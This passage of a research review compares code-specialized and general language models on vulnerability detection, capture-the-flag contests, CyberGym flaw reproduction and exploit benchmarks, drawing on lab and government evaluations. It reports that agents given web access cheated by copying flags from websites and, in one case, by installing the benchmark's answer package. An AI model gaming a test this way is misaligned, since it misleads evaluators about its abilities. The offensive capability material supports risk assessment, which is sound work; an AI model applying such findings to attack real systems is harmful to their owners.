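Both code models are slightly ahead, but with 586 pairs, chance typically moves each figure by almost two percentage points. Kaniewski and colleagues suggest that Vul-RAG's plain-language notes let the general Qwen2.5 make up for its lack of code training. A simpler explanation is that neither the general model nor its code version could do the task, and a test on which both are close to guessing can't show which is better. Two models of about the same size that Qwen and DeepSeek trained for step-by-step reasoning each got 29%, so reasoning training helped at least as much as code training.

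Yes-or-no answers may understate what the models have learned. Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, searched the internal activations of eight models, the numbers a model computes as it reads a function, for a single direction that separates vulnerable code from patched code. In 87–88% of pairs, the vulnerable version lay further along this direction than its fix. But a simple classifier trained to judge functions one at a time ranked a vulnerable function above a safe one at most about 65% of the time, where chance is 50%.

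This suggests that the models represent the relative risk of two versions better than the safety of a single function. But patches often add a check, so the direction might partly reflect added checks instead of danger. Melo and colleagues included both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B but reported only group averages. The group with the general Qwen averaged 85.9% and the group with the coder averaged 83.2%. The first group also contained the code models Code Llama and StarCoder 2, so these averages don't show what code training adds.

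### Searching whole repositories

*VulnGym* (2026) tests whether agents can find flaws in complete projects, using 408 vulnerabilities in 23 repositories. It labels each vulnerability with where an attacker's input enters the program, which operation is dangerous and how the input reaches it. Success at classifying single functions may not carry over to searching a whole project. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) excluded Vul-RAG from its comparison because methods designed for single functions don't directly produce comparable warnings for a whole repository.

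The 2026 repository tests still do not show how code-specialized models compare with their general siblings at finding vulnerable code. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) covers 27 models, including one specialized in searching code, but it does not pair any code-specialized model with its general sibling.

Antares is a family of small models that their developers trained specifically to locate vulnerabilities. *Antares* (2026) reports that the 3-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 0.223 for identifying vulnerable files, close to the 0.229 of OpenAI's general model GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-5 scored 0.048, less than the smaller GPT-5 Mini at 0.098. Antares's developers conclude that training on the task itself matters more than a model's size or general understanding of code. If so, further training on ordinary code may do little to help a model find vulnerable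 files, though confirming this would require comparing coder models with their general siblings.

### Why classification says little about attack

A model that fails at classifying functions as vulnerable or safe can still be useful to an attacker. Ding and colleagues note that it may be impossible to classify a function from its own code, because its safety can depend on whether another part of the program has already checked the input. An agent with access to the whole project can look for that check. It can also run the program to test a suspicion, so false alarms slow an attacker down but need not prevent an attack. Missed flaws also matter less to an attacker, who may need only one, than to a defender, who has to find as many as possible.

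A model can be good at solving security challenges and still be poor at recognizing vulnerable code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on the Cybench contest challenges but classified only 52.6% of the functions in PrimeVul's pairs correctly, where guessing gives 50%.

A model could top a classification benchmark without being able to attack anything, because it can correctly label code as vulnerable without identifying the faulty line, the input that triggers it or a way for an attacker to reach it. Benchmarks such as CyberGym, which require a working proof of concept, are closer to what an attacker does.

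## Capture-the-flag contests, before and after training on attacks

A contest challenge requires the model to recover a flag, not just give a yes-or-no label. Researchers sometimes choose a code-specialized model for this task because they assume coding skill will help. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), for example, uses Qwen2.5-Coder-32B "for its strong coding capabilities". But in published results, code models solve about as many challenges as general models of similar size, or fewer, and a short round of training on solved security challenges helps more than a coding background.

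### Three benchmarks in one harness

Most of the evidence comes from three benchmarks at different skill levels. InterCode-CTF has 100 challenges from picoCTF, Carnegie Mellon University's contest for high-school students. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) has 200 challenges from a yearly university-level competition at New York University. Cybench has 40 professional-level challenges.

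Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, ran a range of models on all three benchmarks. They left out 17 challenges, mostly because a server had gone offline or a configuration file was missing. The remaining 323 comprised 91 from InterCode-CTF, 192 from NYU CTF Bench and 40 from Cybench. Every model used the same harness, ENIGMA+, which provides a Linux command line and tools for debugging programs, taking compiled programs apart and connecting to remote servers. Each attempt was limited to 40 turns. This makes for a more even comparison than a spending limit, which would let cheaper models take more turns.

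Cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does without its source code) make up more than half of the 323 tasks, so they weigh heavily in a model's score. Attacks on compiled programs and on websites, the two categories closest to exploit writing, make up only a fifth.

### Scores before security training

The table gives results for open-weight models with no extra security training. The paper reports percentages, which correspond to the whole numbers of tasks shown here.

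| Model | InterCode-CTF (91) | NYU CTF Bench (192) | Cybench (40) | All (323) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 31 | 4 | 0 | 35 (10.8%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 38 | 3 | 2 | 43 (13.3%) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 40 | 6 | 2 | 48 (14.9%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 55 | 5 | 5 | 65 (20.1%) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 62 | 9 | 4 | 75 (23.2%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 60 | 9 | 2 | 71 (22.0%) |
| Qwen3-Coder | 64 | 11 | 4 | 79 (24.5%) |
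| Kimi K2 | 66 | 9 | 6 | 81 (25.1%) |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 75 | 12 | 11 | 98 (30.3%) |

Qwen2.5-Coder solves four more tasks than the general Qwen3 at 32 billion parameters, but 17 fewer at 14 billion and eight fewer at the smallest size. The four-task lead could easily be chance, though the 17-task gap is harder to explain that way. In a related experiment by the same team, changing only how one model chose its next token also made a difference of about four tasks. The model solved 9.9% of the NYU tasks when it always chose the most likely token and 7.7% on average when it chose with some randomness.

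However, Qwen3 is the generation after Qwen2.5, so Qwen2.5-Coder's deficit may be due to its age rather than its specialization.

Most of the solved tasks are also easy. Of the 75 that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved, 62 came from the high-school contest. Yet most of the larger models solved a smaller share of the university-level tasks than of the professional ones (6% against 28% for DeepSeek-V3). Faulty tasks may partly explain this. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) found 26 challenges in NYU CTF Bench with problems such as missing or incomplete files, but Zhuo and his co-authors had excluded only eight.

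Despite its agent training, Qwen3-Coder solved only four more tasks than Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Among general models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 solved two more than Qwen3-Coder, and DeepSeek-V3 solved 19 more. The results don't give Qwen3-Coder's parameter count, so they don't support a comparison by size. More attempts would raise its score. With ten attempts at each Cybench task, Qwen3-Coder solved 10 of the 40, according to Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026).

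The scores listed for Qwen2.5-Coder may also have come from a different model. The same team's other paper, *Cyber-Zero* (2025), by Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, gives identical figures for every size and benchmark but attributes them to Qwen2.5-Instruct, the general model. However, it cites the Qwen2.5-Coder technical report next to that name, and it describes the 32-billion-parameter version as the base of another model that was built on Qwen2.5-Coder. This evidence and the label in the CTF-Dojo paper suggest that the scores belong to the code model, but neither paper confirms this. If they belong to the general model, the first six rows of the table only compare two generations of general models, but the results show no advantage for code models in either case.

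### Training on solved challenges

The team's two papers also measured the effect of training directly on attacks. For CTF-Dojo, the researchers took 658 old contest challenges from an archive at Arizona State University and used a language model to set up each one in its own container. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder then tried to solve them, with hints from published solutions where these existed. The researchers removed the hints from the records and kept only attempts that captured the flag, up to two per challenge. This left 486 recorded solutions to 274 challenges.

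Fine-tuning on these 486 solutions raised the number of tasks Qwen3-32B solved from 71 (22.0%) to 103 (31.9%). Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B each solved 18 more tasks. Scores rose almost in proportion to the number of training solutions, so a larger collection would probably have raised them further.

Qwen3-32B scored slightly higher after training on solutions from DeepSeek-V3 alone (31.3%) than on solutions from the code-specialized Qwen3-Coder alone (29.4%). Over repeated attempts, DeepSeek-V3 had solved 230 of the 658 challenges and Qwen3-Coder had solved 225, with 181 in common. Training on both models' solutions worked best, probably because each model had solved some challenges that the other hadn't.

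Cyber-Zero needed no working challenges. The researchers collected 6,188 write-ups, in which contestants explain how they solved a challenge, and had two copies of DeepSeek-V3 act out the solutions. One copy played the contestant and typed commands. The other, which had read the write-up, played the computer, making up a plausible response to each command and occasionally giving a hint. Filtering left 9,464 simulated solutions, about 20 times as many as CTF-Dojo's 486 real ones. Training on them raised Qwen3-32B's score to 33.4%, only five tasks more than training on CTF-Dojo's solutions had achieved. The two smaller models solved 11 and 14 more tasks with Cyber-Zero's solutions than with CTF-Dojo's.

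Some of this improvement has little to do with security. An untrained model often repeats a failed command until it runs out of turns. Qwen3-8B issued the same command three times in a row in 46% of its attempts before Cyber-Zero training and 19% afterwards. For Qwen3-32B, the share fell from 17% to 7%. The simulated solutions also followed the test harness's format, so the models learned to operate the harness as well as to attack.

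Material about attacks is not enough by itself either, and a model evidently also needs examples of recovering from mistakes. In a variant of the experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote each solution in a single pass, which left out most of the errors. Training on these solutions cut Qwen3-8B's score on the high-school contest from 41.8% to 25.3%, while training on the original simulations raised it to 64.8%. The single-pass solutions also made the model repeat itself more often.

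Before releasing gpt-oss, a general open-weight model, OpenAI also fine-tuned a version for hacking to estimate what a determined attacker could make of it. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that this version performed about as well as o3, a closed model that OpenAI already offered.

### Whether a coding background helps the training

A code-specialized model might do poorly in contests at first and still be the better starting point for attack training, because it would only have to learn security. Cyber-Zero is the closest test of this idea. It trained Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and SWE-agent-LM on the same 9,464 solutions. SWE-agent-LM is a family of models made by training Qwen2.5-Coder further as a software engineering agent. The table shows the share of the 323 tasks that each model solved.

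| Starting model | Before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 23.2% | 9.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.1% | 29.1% | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.0% | 33.4% | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (general or Coder) | 10.8% | 16.8% | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (general or Coder) | 14.9% | 25.7% | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (general or Coder) | 23.2% | 27.9% | 4.6 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 0% | 16.7% | 16.7 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 12.7% | 26.3% | 13.6 |

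SWE-agent-LM gained the most from training on attacks, but only because it started so low. After training, its 7-billion-parameter version solved 54 tasks, the same number as Qwen2.5-7B. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 85, five fewer than Qwen2.5-32B. Qwen3, a general model, solved many more tasks than either family at every size they shared. This may be because Qwen3 is a newer generation, so Qwen2.5 is the closer comparison for SWE-agent-LM. Compared with Qwen2.5, SWE-agent-LM's extra software training brought no benefit.

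Zhuo and colleagues conclude that skills for debugging and completing code do not transfer to cybersecurity, but their evidence is weaker than the scores suggest. They found that SWE-agent-LM-7B failed to follow basic instructions, and a model that can't operate the harness scores zero regardless of its security knowledge. The model caught up with Qwen2.5-7B after training on attacks, which suggests that its earlier bug-fixing practice had damaged its ability to work in an unfamiliar setting more than its underlying knowledge.

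The larger version, SWE-agent-LM-32B, is better evidence because it could still follow basic instructions. It solved 41 tasks, while Qwen2.5-32B solved 75. If the Qwen2.5 scores come from the code model, the comparison is direct, and training the model to fix bugs as an agent lowered its score by almost half. If they come from the general model, the drop combines the effects of code pretraining and agent training. Either way, the result is evidence against the idea that agent training on software carries over to offensive tasks, at least for open models of this size and period.

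A year later, results for newer models were more mixed. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that other developers had made by further training the same general model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with an emphasis on coding. The original model solved 19.7% of NYU CTF Bench. Of the two models trained from it, Ornith 1.5 solved 23.4% and Nex-N2-mini solved 4.8%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 188 tasks, of which the original would have solved 37, Ornith 44 and Nex-N2-mini nine.

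The two descendants share a base and a size, so this comparison avoids the mismatch between Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen3. Li and colleagues infer that coding-oriented training "does not reliably transfer" to contests and that the result depends on whether the training examples teach the reasoning that contests need. The first claim follows from their scores. The second is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the examples. Nex-N2-mini's sharp drop also resembles SWE-agent-LM's, so it too may partly reflect trouble with the harness. Ornith's gain of seven tasks is small by comparison.

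Training directly on security tasks had a more consistent effect. The Feyospace team fine-tuned three general Qwen models on 164,269 recorded solutions, about five-sixths to security and hardware tasks and the rest to ordinary coding tasks. The table shows the models' scores on Cybench, NYU CTF Bench and a set of web-security challenges from the company XBOW.

| Starting model | Contest score before | Contest score after |
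|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33.2% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 45.5% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 28.3% | 40.1% |

The model with the highest starting score gained the least, 6.7 points. On CyberGym's proof-of-concept tasks, the same training raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score from 9.8% to 51.3%. Before training, that model often submitted one guess after another to the checking software. Afterward, it submitted fewer attempts and prepared each one more carefully. The training data mixed coding with security, so the experiment doesn't isolate how much the coding part contributed.

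### Where scores stand in 2026

Leading models now score far above the 2025 results. Merves, Conaway and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks*, ran ten models from seven providers on all 200 NYU challenges. The general models Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 59% and 52%. The best score on the same benchmark in the CTF-Dojo comparison a year earlier was 18%, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two studies used different harnesses, but a difference that large must mostly reflect better models. Developers have since released stronger models.

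High-school contests are no longer much use for testing leading models. OpenAI has stopped reporting results on them because they are so easy that the results reveal nothing about risk. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes contest challenges that people without security expertise can now solve in under an hour if they can install Claude Code.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models five attempts at each of 70 narrow hacking tasks. The open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the two most capable models from four months earlier, the general-purpose Claude Opus 4.6 and the code-specialized GPT-5.3-Codex. Those two models performed similarly, but this is weak evidence about the effect of specialization, because they come from different companies and OpenAI had trained GPT-5.3-Codex directly to find vulnerabilities.

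The software around a model can matter as much as the model itself. Merves and colleagues gained 9.5 percentage points by switching from Ubuntu, a common version of Linux, to Kali, a version for security work, on which they had installed more than 100 hacking tools. With the tools installed, extra prompting often made results worse.

*Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) tested the general model GPT-5 in three harnesses. It solved 70 penetration-testing challenges in OpenAI's Codex harness, 57 in OpenCode and 58 in Pi. (OpenAI's code-specialized models are also called Codex.) Runs in Codex cost more than twice as much because the agent kept exploring where it gave up in the other two. In a second run, GPT-5 again solved 70 challenges in Codex, but its total in Pi fell from 58 to 46. Differences between code and general models in these contests are often smaller than that 12-challenge drop,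 which occurred with the same model and software.

### Solutions that leak into training

Contest scores can also overstate ability because contestants publish their solutions after an event, often on GitHub, and a model may have been trained on them. Zhang and colleagues note that most of the NYU challenges predate the training cutoffs of the models first tested on them. OpenAI left its hacking-trained version of gpt-oss out of its results for the university-level challenges because that version's training had included them.

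In experiments by Zhuo and his co-authors, Qwen3-Coder solved 23.9% of the 658 CTF-Dojo challenges unaided and 32.5% when the researchers added available write-ups to the prompts, with the flags removed. Only 150 challenges had a matching write-up, so the benefit per write-up was much larger than those percentages suggest. A model that partly memorized a solution in training might get a similar but smaller boost.

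Lee and colleagues tested for memorization by entering agents in five live contests, before anyone had published solutions. Three models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) averaged 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench and 6.3% in the live contests. Memorized solutions may explain the drop, but the live challenges may also have been harder. In a second test, the researchers told the agents to ignore any prior knowledge of the challenge and rely on their own reasoning, and scores on NYU CTF Bench fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. That instruction may also have discouraged the models from using legitimate security knowledge.

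Agents with internet access can cheat by looking up the flags. When the same researchers let an agent search the web, its score rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, and in 63 of them the agent copied a flag from a website or another outside source. One agent installed the benchmark's own software package, which contained every answer.

If leaks favour any models, they should favour code-specialized ones, which train more heavily on GitHub, so Qwen2.5-Coder's lack of a clear lead is more telling. However, Qwen3 is newer, and more write-ups may have appeared online before its training. In preparing data for the security-trained models, CTF-Dojo removed three challenges that overlapped with the benchmarks, and Cyber-Zero excluded write-ups from every competition the benchmarks cover. These steps stop the fine-tuning from teaching the answers but can't remove what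 the original models had already learned.

Leaked solutions don't explain every success. In *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in three live contests with new challenges. It solved ten challenges across the three contests and, in the most prestigious, finished 25th of the 368 teams that solved at least one. GPT-5 had some human help, as people pasted in some of the challenges by hand and showed it its error messages.

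### What contests leave out

One challenge that GPT-5 solved shows how far contest skill can be from ordinary programming. It supplied 19 signed messages and the code of a home-made signing scheme, and the task was to recover the secret key. The scheme hid the key by adding random noise, but the noise was uneven, flipping a bit 42% of the time instead of 50%. Together, the messages gave 760 noisy readings of each bit of the key. About 441 of these would be 1 if the true bit was 1, and about 319 if it was 0. Chance typically moves the count by only about 14, so counting the 1s for each bit reveals the key. GPT-5 solved the challenge in 35 minutes, while the median time among the teams that solved it was almost six hours.

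The difficult part of this challenge was statistical, so a model that is better at mathematics could beat one that is better at programming. About a quarter of the tasks in the three benchmarks involve cryptography, so a code model's average score may hide an advantage in some categories and a weakness in others. On the CTF-Dojo challenges, Qwen3-Coder beat Qwen3-32B in five of six categories and trailed in the miscellaneous category (25% against 32%). Its largest lead was in forensics (36% against 8%), which involves reconstructing events from files and recorded network traffic and isn't where training on source code would most obviously help.

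Contest organizers also remove much of the uncertainty that a real attacker faces. They plant a flaw, usually hand over the relevant files, and guarantee that a solution exists. An attacker studying an ordinary program may spend weeks on it without knowing whether there is anything to find. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, plants no flaws in the systems it uses for its newer evaluations and doesn't tell the model where to look. These systems also keep their normal defences, such as authentication and sandboxing (confining a program so that it can't affect the rest of the machine). Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that the company made this change because models are reaching the top of many established benchmarks, and the remaining ones often rely on documented flaws or public write-ups.

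Single challenges don't test how the stages of an attack depend on each other. In a real campaign, an early mistake can alert the defenders or close off a later step, whereas a contestant who fails one challenge moves on to the next. Irregular designed *CyScenarioBench* to address this weakness.

Good contest results don't guarantee that a model can write a serious exploit. The three Feyospace models solved between 40% and 52% of their contest challenges, but none reached either of the two highest levels on the browser flaws in ExploitBench. At those levels, an exploit gains general access to memory or runs the attacker's own code.

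## Reproducing and exploiting flaws in real software

Flaws in real software are accidental, unlike those planted in contest challenges, and are often buried in hundreds of thousands of lines of code. On CyberGym, the main benchmark of real flaws, three models trained specifically to repair software reproduced at most 2% of the flaws in 2025. By August 2026, leading models reproduced more than 80%. The open-weight models that came closest to the leading models that year were general-purpose, though the strongest of them improved sharply at writing exploits after further training on coding and agent work.

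### Exploit puzzles in 2024

Early tests of exploit writing used small invented programs, because the models of the time could do little with real ones. *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a test suite from Meta, generated most of its programs at random so that models couldn't rely on memorized answers. The model read a program of about 100 lines and had to supply an input that put the program into a particular state.

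| Task | What the input has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| String puzzles (C, JavaScript, Python) | Meet every condition that the program checks | Share of conditions met |
| SQL injection (Python) | Change a value in the program's database | 0 or 1 |
| Basic buffer overflow (C) | Overrun a block of memory and set a nearby number to a required value | 0.5 for the overrun, 1 for the right value |
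| Other memory flaws (C, C++) | Exploit one of several kinds of flaw | 0 or 1 |

CodeLlama-70b was among the three best models, along with the general-purpose GPT-4-turbo and Llama 3 70B, and scores tended to rise with model size. None of the models did well. Most scored 0 on every SQL injection task, and most also scored 0 on the buffer overflows. GPT-4-turbo scored 20% on SQL injection.

The differences between models must therefore come largely from the string puzzles, which resemble hacking the least and give partial credit for meeting easy conditions. One published example checks 20 conditions, some harder, such as having exactly 17 different characters, and some easy, such as containing a letter or not being a palindrome. The text "Hello123" meets 12 of the 20, for a score of 0.6.

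Bhatt and colleagues conclude that models with broad programming ability are better at exploitation. CodeLlama-70b gives this some support, because Meta built it from Llama 2 and it still did about as well as a general model from the next generation. The fair comparison would be with Llama 2 70B, which is not among the models they single out. CodeLlama-70b's score may also understate its ability, because it refused 70% of harmless but suspicious-sounding questions in another part of the suite and may have refused some of the exploit tasks too.

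### How CyberGym works

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) collects 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects, including FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL. All of them came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continually fuzzes widely used software. The service keeps the input that first triggered each flaw, so every task has a known solution.

In the standard version of the test, an agent receives the source code from before the fix and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long. The description usually gives the flaw's approximate location and cause. The agent then has to build a proof of concept. It can submit as many inputs as its step limit allows, and it sees how the program responds to each one.

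An input counts as a success if it crashes the unpatched version of the program but not the patched one. If it crashes both, it has triggered some other flaw. Wang and colleagues compiled both versions with sanitizers, which are extra checks that stop a program as soon as it misuses memory. Errors that would normally go unnoticed therefore count as crashes too.

The typical project has more than 1,000 files and almost 400,000 lines of code, while the typical fix changes seven lines in a single file. A model trained on bug fixes has practised making changes of that size. But to trigger the flaw, the agent has to construct a file that passes all the program's earlier checks and reaches the faulty lines. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research which found that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report.

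In CyberGym, a successful proof of concept only has to crash the program, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can turn the flaw into an exploit. Nearly all the flaws it covers are memory errors in C and C++.

### Models trained to fix bugs

The researchers tested eleven models in OpenHands, an open-source coding harness, with at most 100 steps per task. They turned off extended reasoning where they could, to save money. The table shows results for eight of the models. Five are general models, and the three in the last row are specialized in software engineering.

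| Model | Flaws reproduced |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 7.8% |
| o4-mini | 2.5% |
| SWE-Gym-32B, R2E-Gym-32B and OpenHands-LM-32B | 2.0% or less each |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the specialized models generalize poorly from repairing software to reproducing vulnerabilities. The developers of all three models had tuned them for OpenHands, so an unfamiliar harness can't explain this weakness, though it might explain SWE-agent-LM's poor contest results.

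The gap to Claude Sonnet 4 is weak evidence about the effect of specialization, since Claude is probably a much larger model. The study's two general open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3, make a better comparison. Both scored below GPT-4.1's 9.4% even though they have at least seven times as many parameters as the specialized models, so low scores were evidently common among open models at the time. The study included no general model with 32 billion parameters, nor the models from which developers made the three specialized ones. It therefore shows that practice at fixing bugs wasn't enough to make a model of this size good at CyberGym, but it doesn't show that the practice made the model worse.

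A model can also score low for reasons other than a lack of skill. The general model o4-mini often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, which ended the attempt. On a sample of 300 tasks, GPT-5 scored 7.7% with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning, the best result in the study.

A harness designed for security gave no clear advantage. GPT-4.1 did about equally well in two coding harnesses and two built for capture-the-flag challenges, but it reproduced different flaws in each. Together, the four runs reproduced 18.4% of the flaws, almost twice as many as the best single run.

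Reproducing a known flaw is easier than finding a new one, but models that are better at one seem to be better at the other. The researchers also ran agents on the current versions of 431 projects without giving them descriptions of any vulnerabilities. They confirmed that agents using GPT-4.1 found seven previously unknown vulnerabilities and agents using GPT-5 with high reasoning found 22.

### Small general models in late 2026

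Models small enough to run on a single graphics card can now reproduce some of these flaws. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) tested twelve configurations of general-purpose Qwen models on ten CyberGym tasks, varying the model generation, size and numerical precision. Each configuration had three attempts at every task, of up to two hours each.

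Of the 360 attempts, 211 succeeded. The success rate was 85% on the six easier tasks and 19% on the four harder ones. Even the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, succeeded in 14 of its 18 attempts at the easier tasks, although two of those tasks accept almost any input. It and the 9-billion-parameter model each failed all 12 attempts at the harder tasks. The best configuration, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 at reduced precision, succeeded in eight of its 12 attempts at the harder tasks.

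In almost every attempt that the researchers read closely, including the failures, the model named the vulnerable function and correctly explained the flaw. In the failed attempts, the model went wrong when it tried to build an input to trigger the flaw. One task involved a flaw in how GraphicsMagick, an image-processing program, reads a certain type of file. In 13 of the 36 attempts, every file the model submitted had the wrong first byte, so the program rejected them all before reaching the flaw. In one of those 13, the model submitted 243 different files with the same mistake. In another attempt, a model made the mistake 27 times before it inspected its file, corrected the byte and crashed the program on the next try.

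Naming the flaw demonstrates limited skill, because the task description often reveals most of it. Models that had to separate vulnerable functions from patched ones without that hint did little better than guessing. Code training might help most at the stage where the study's models failed, because producing a file in an exact format and checking one's own output is closer to everyday programming than naming a flaw is. The study included no code-specialized models, so its results can't confirm this.

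The success rates can't be compared with scores on the full benchmark. The 4-billion-parameter model's 47% success rate doesn't show that it is better than GPT-5, which scored 22.0% the year before. CyberGym's developers chose the ten tasks to balance flaws that leading agents usually reproduce with flaws that they rarely do, so the ten are not a random sample of the 1,507. The ten also tend to need shorter inputs, which are much easier to get right. The known solution is longer than 100 bytes for four of them, compared with about two-thirds of the full benchmark. With only ten tasks, a single one moves the score by ten points, and repeating each task three times doesn't add new flaws. García-Carrasco and colleagues warn against reading their rates as a benchmark score.

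### Government tests of open-weight models

In 2026 the British and American governments tested the open-weight models that looked most capable of hacking. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, measured both coding and attack skills in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The tests included PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult contest challenges. For ExploitBench, CAISI measured the share of milestones a model reached, from triggering the flaw to running its own code in the browser engine.

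| Model | PortBench | SWE-bench Verified | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 80.1% | 89.6% | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.7% | 87.1% | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 41.7% | 75.3% | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 43.8% | 73.6% | not tested | 32% (estimate) |

The four models with an ExploitBench score rank in the same order on PortBench. This fits the idea that coding and exploitation improve together, but a comparison of four models that differ in size, developer and training can't show that one skill produces the other. The order also depends on the coding test, since Opus 4.8 is ahead of GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified.

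AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for open models in 2025. Part of its evidence was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours to complete. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

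UK AISI and CAISI (2026) then jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. It reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench it scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24% in this comparison, but it failed to run its own code with any of the 41 flaws. The most capable closed models did so with 20 on average.

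The network had no active defenders, and nothing happened if a model set off an alarm, so these results overstate what the models could do against a well-protected company. However, an attacker with a fixed budget could make more attempts with an open model. AISI estimated that, at list prices, one full attempt at the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

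AISI couldn't tell whether models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they couldn't sustain a long plan. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) points to the second explanation. GLM-5.2 solved three short technical tasks that required several exploitation steps, but none of the multi-stage scenarios in CyScenarioBench and none of the open-ended research tasks in FrontierCyber. It often completed the early stages of an attack but failed to build on them. If the main limit is sustaining a long plan, training models as agents on long software projects might make them better at attacks even if it teaches them nothing about security.

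None of these leading open-weight models is specialized for code as Qwen-Coder is. GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding when it came out, according to CAISI, but it also scored 91% on a test of graduate-level science and above 95% on three mathematics tests. AISI picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as candidates for the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity, which suggests it didn't expect a dedicated code model to do better.

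### What further coding training did for GLM

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026, comes closest to a test of specialization among the leading models because it shares a base with its predecessor, GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes it as GLM-5.2 with further fine-tuning for coding and agent work. The table combines Z.ai's figures for its own models, as listed by EvoLink (2026), with those for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

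| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |

The further training more than doubled the ExploitBench score but added only about seven points on CyberGym, where GLM-5.2 had less room to improve. GLM-5.3 now matches Mythos 5 at crashing programs but remains well behind at exploiting them. On ExploitGym, another test of exploit writing, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in six hours, compared with 247 for Mythos 5.

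Z.ai presents the new skill as a by-product. In its announcement, the company said cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up the later stages of training (quoted in Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results*, 2026). If that is right, GLM-5.3 is the best evidence so far that training for coding and agent work can improve exploit writing. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) notes that Chinese labs also fine-tune open models to be better at cyber tasks. Unless Z.ai shows that its training tasks included no security work, training on such work could explain part of the gain.

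GLM-5 and GLM-5.1, an earlier pair of models with the same base, fit the same pattern. In *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo found that GLM-5.1 stood out among open-weight models and matched Claude Opus at finding bugs. Iozzo concludes that the later stages of training matter more than a model's architecture, and that a good harness closes most of the remaining gap.

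Z.ai also published a register of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects alongside GLM-5.3, but the register is poor evidence of the model's ability. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, one security company submitted 56% of the findings, and university laboratories and other firms submitted many of the rest. Only 53 were public by 18 August, so outsiders could check very few of them.

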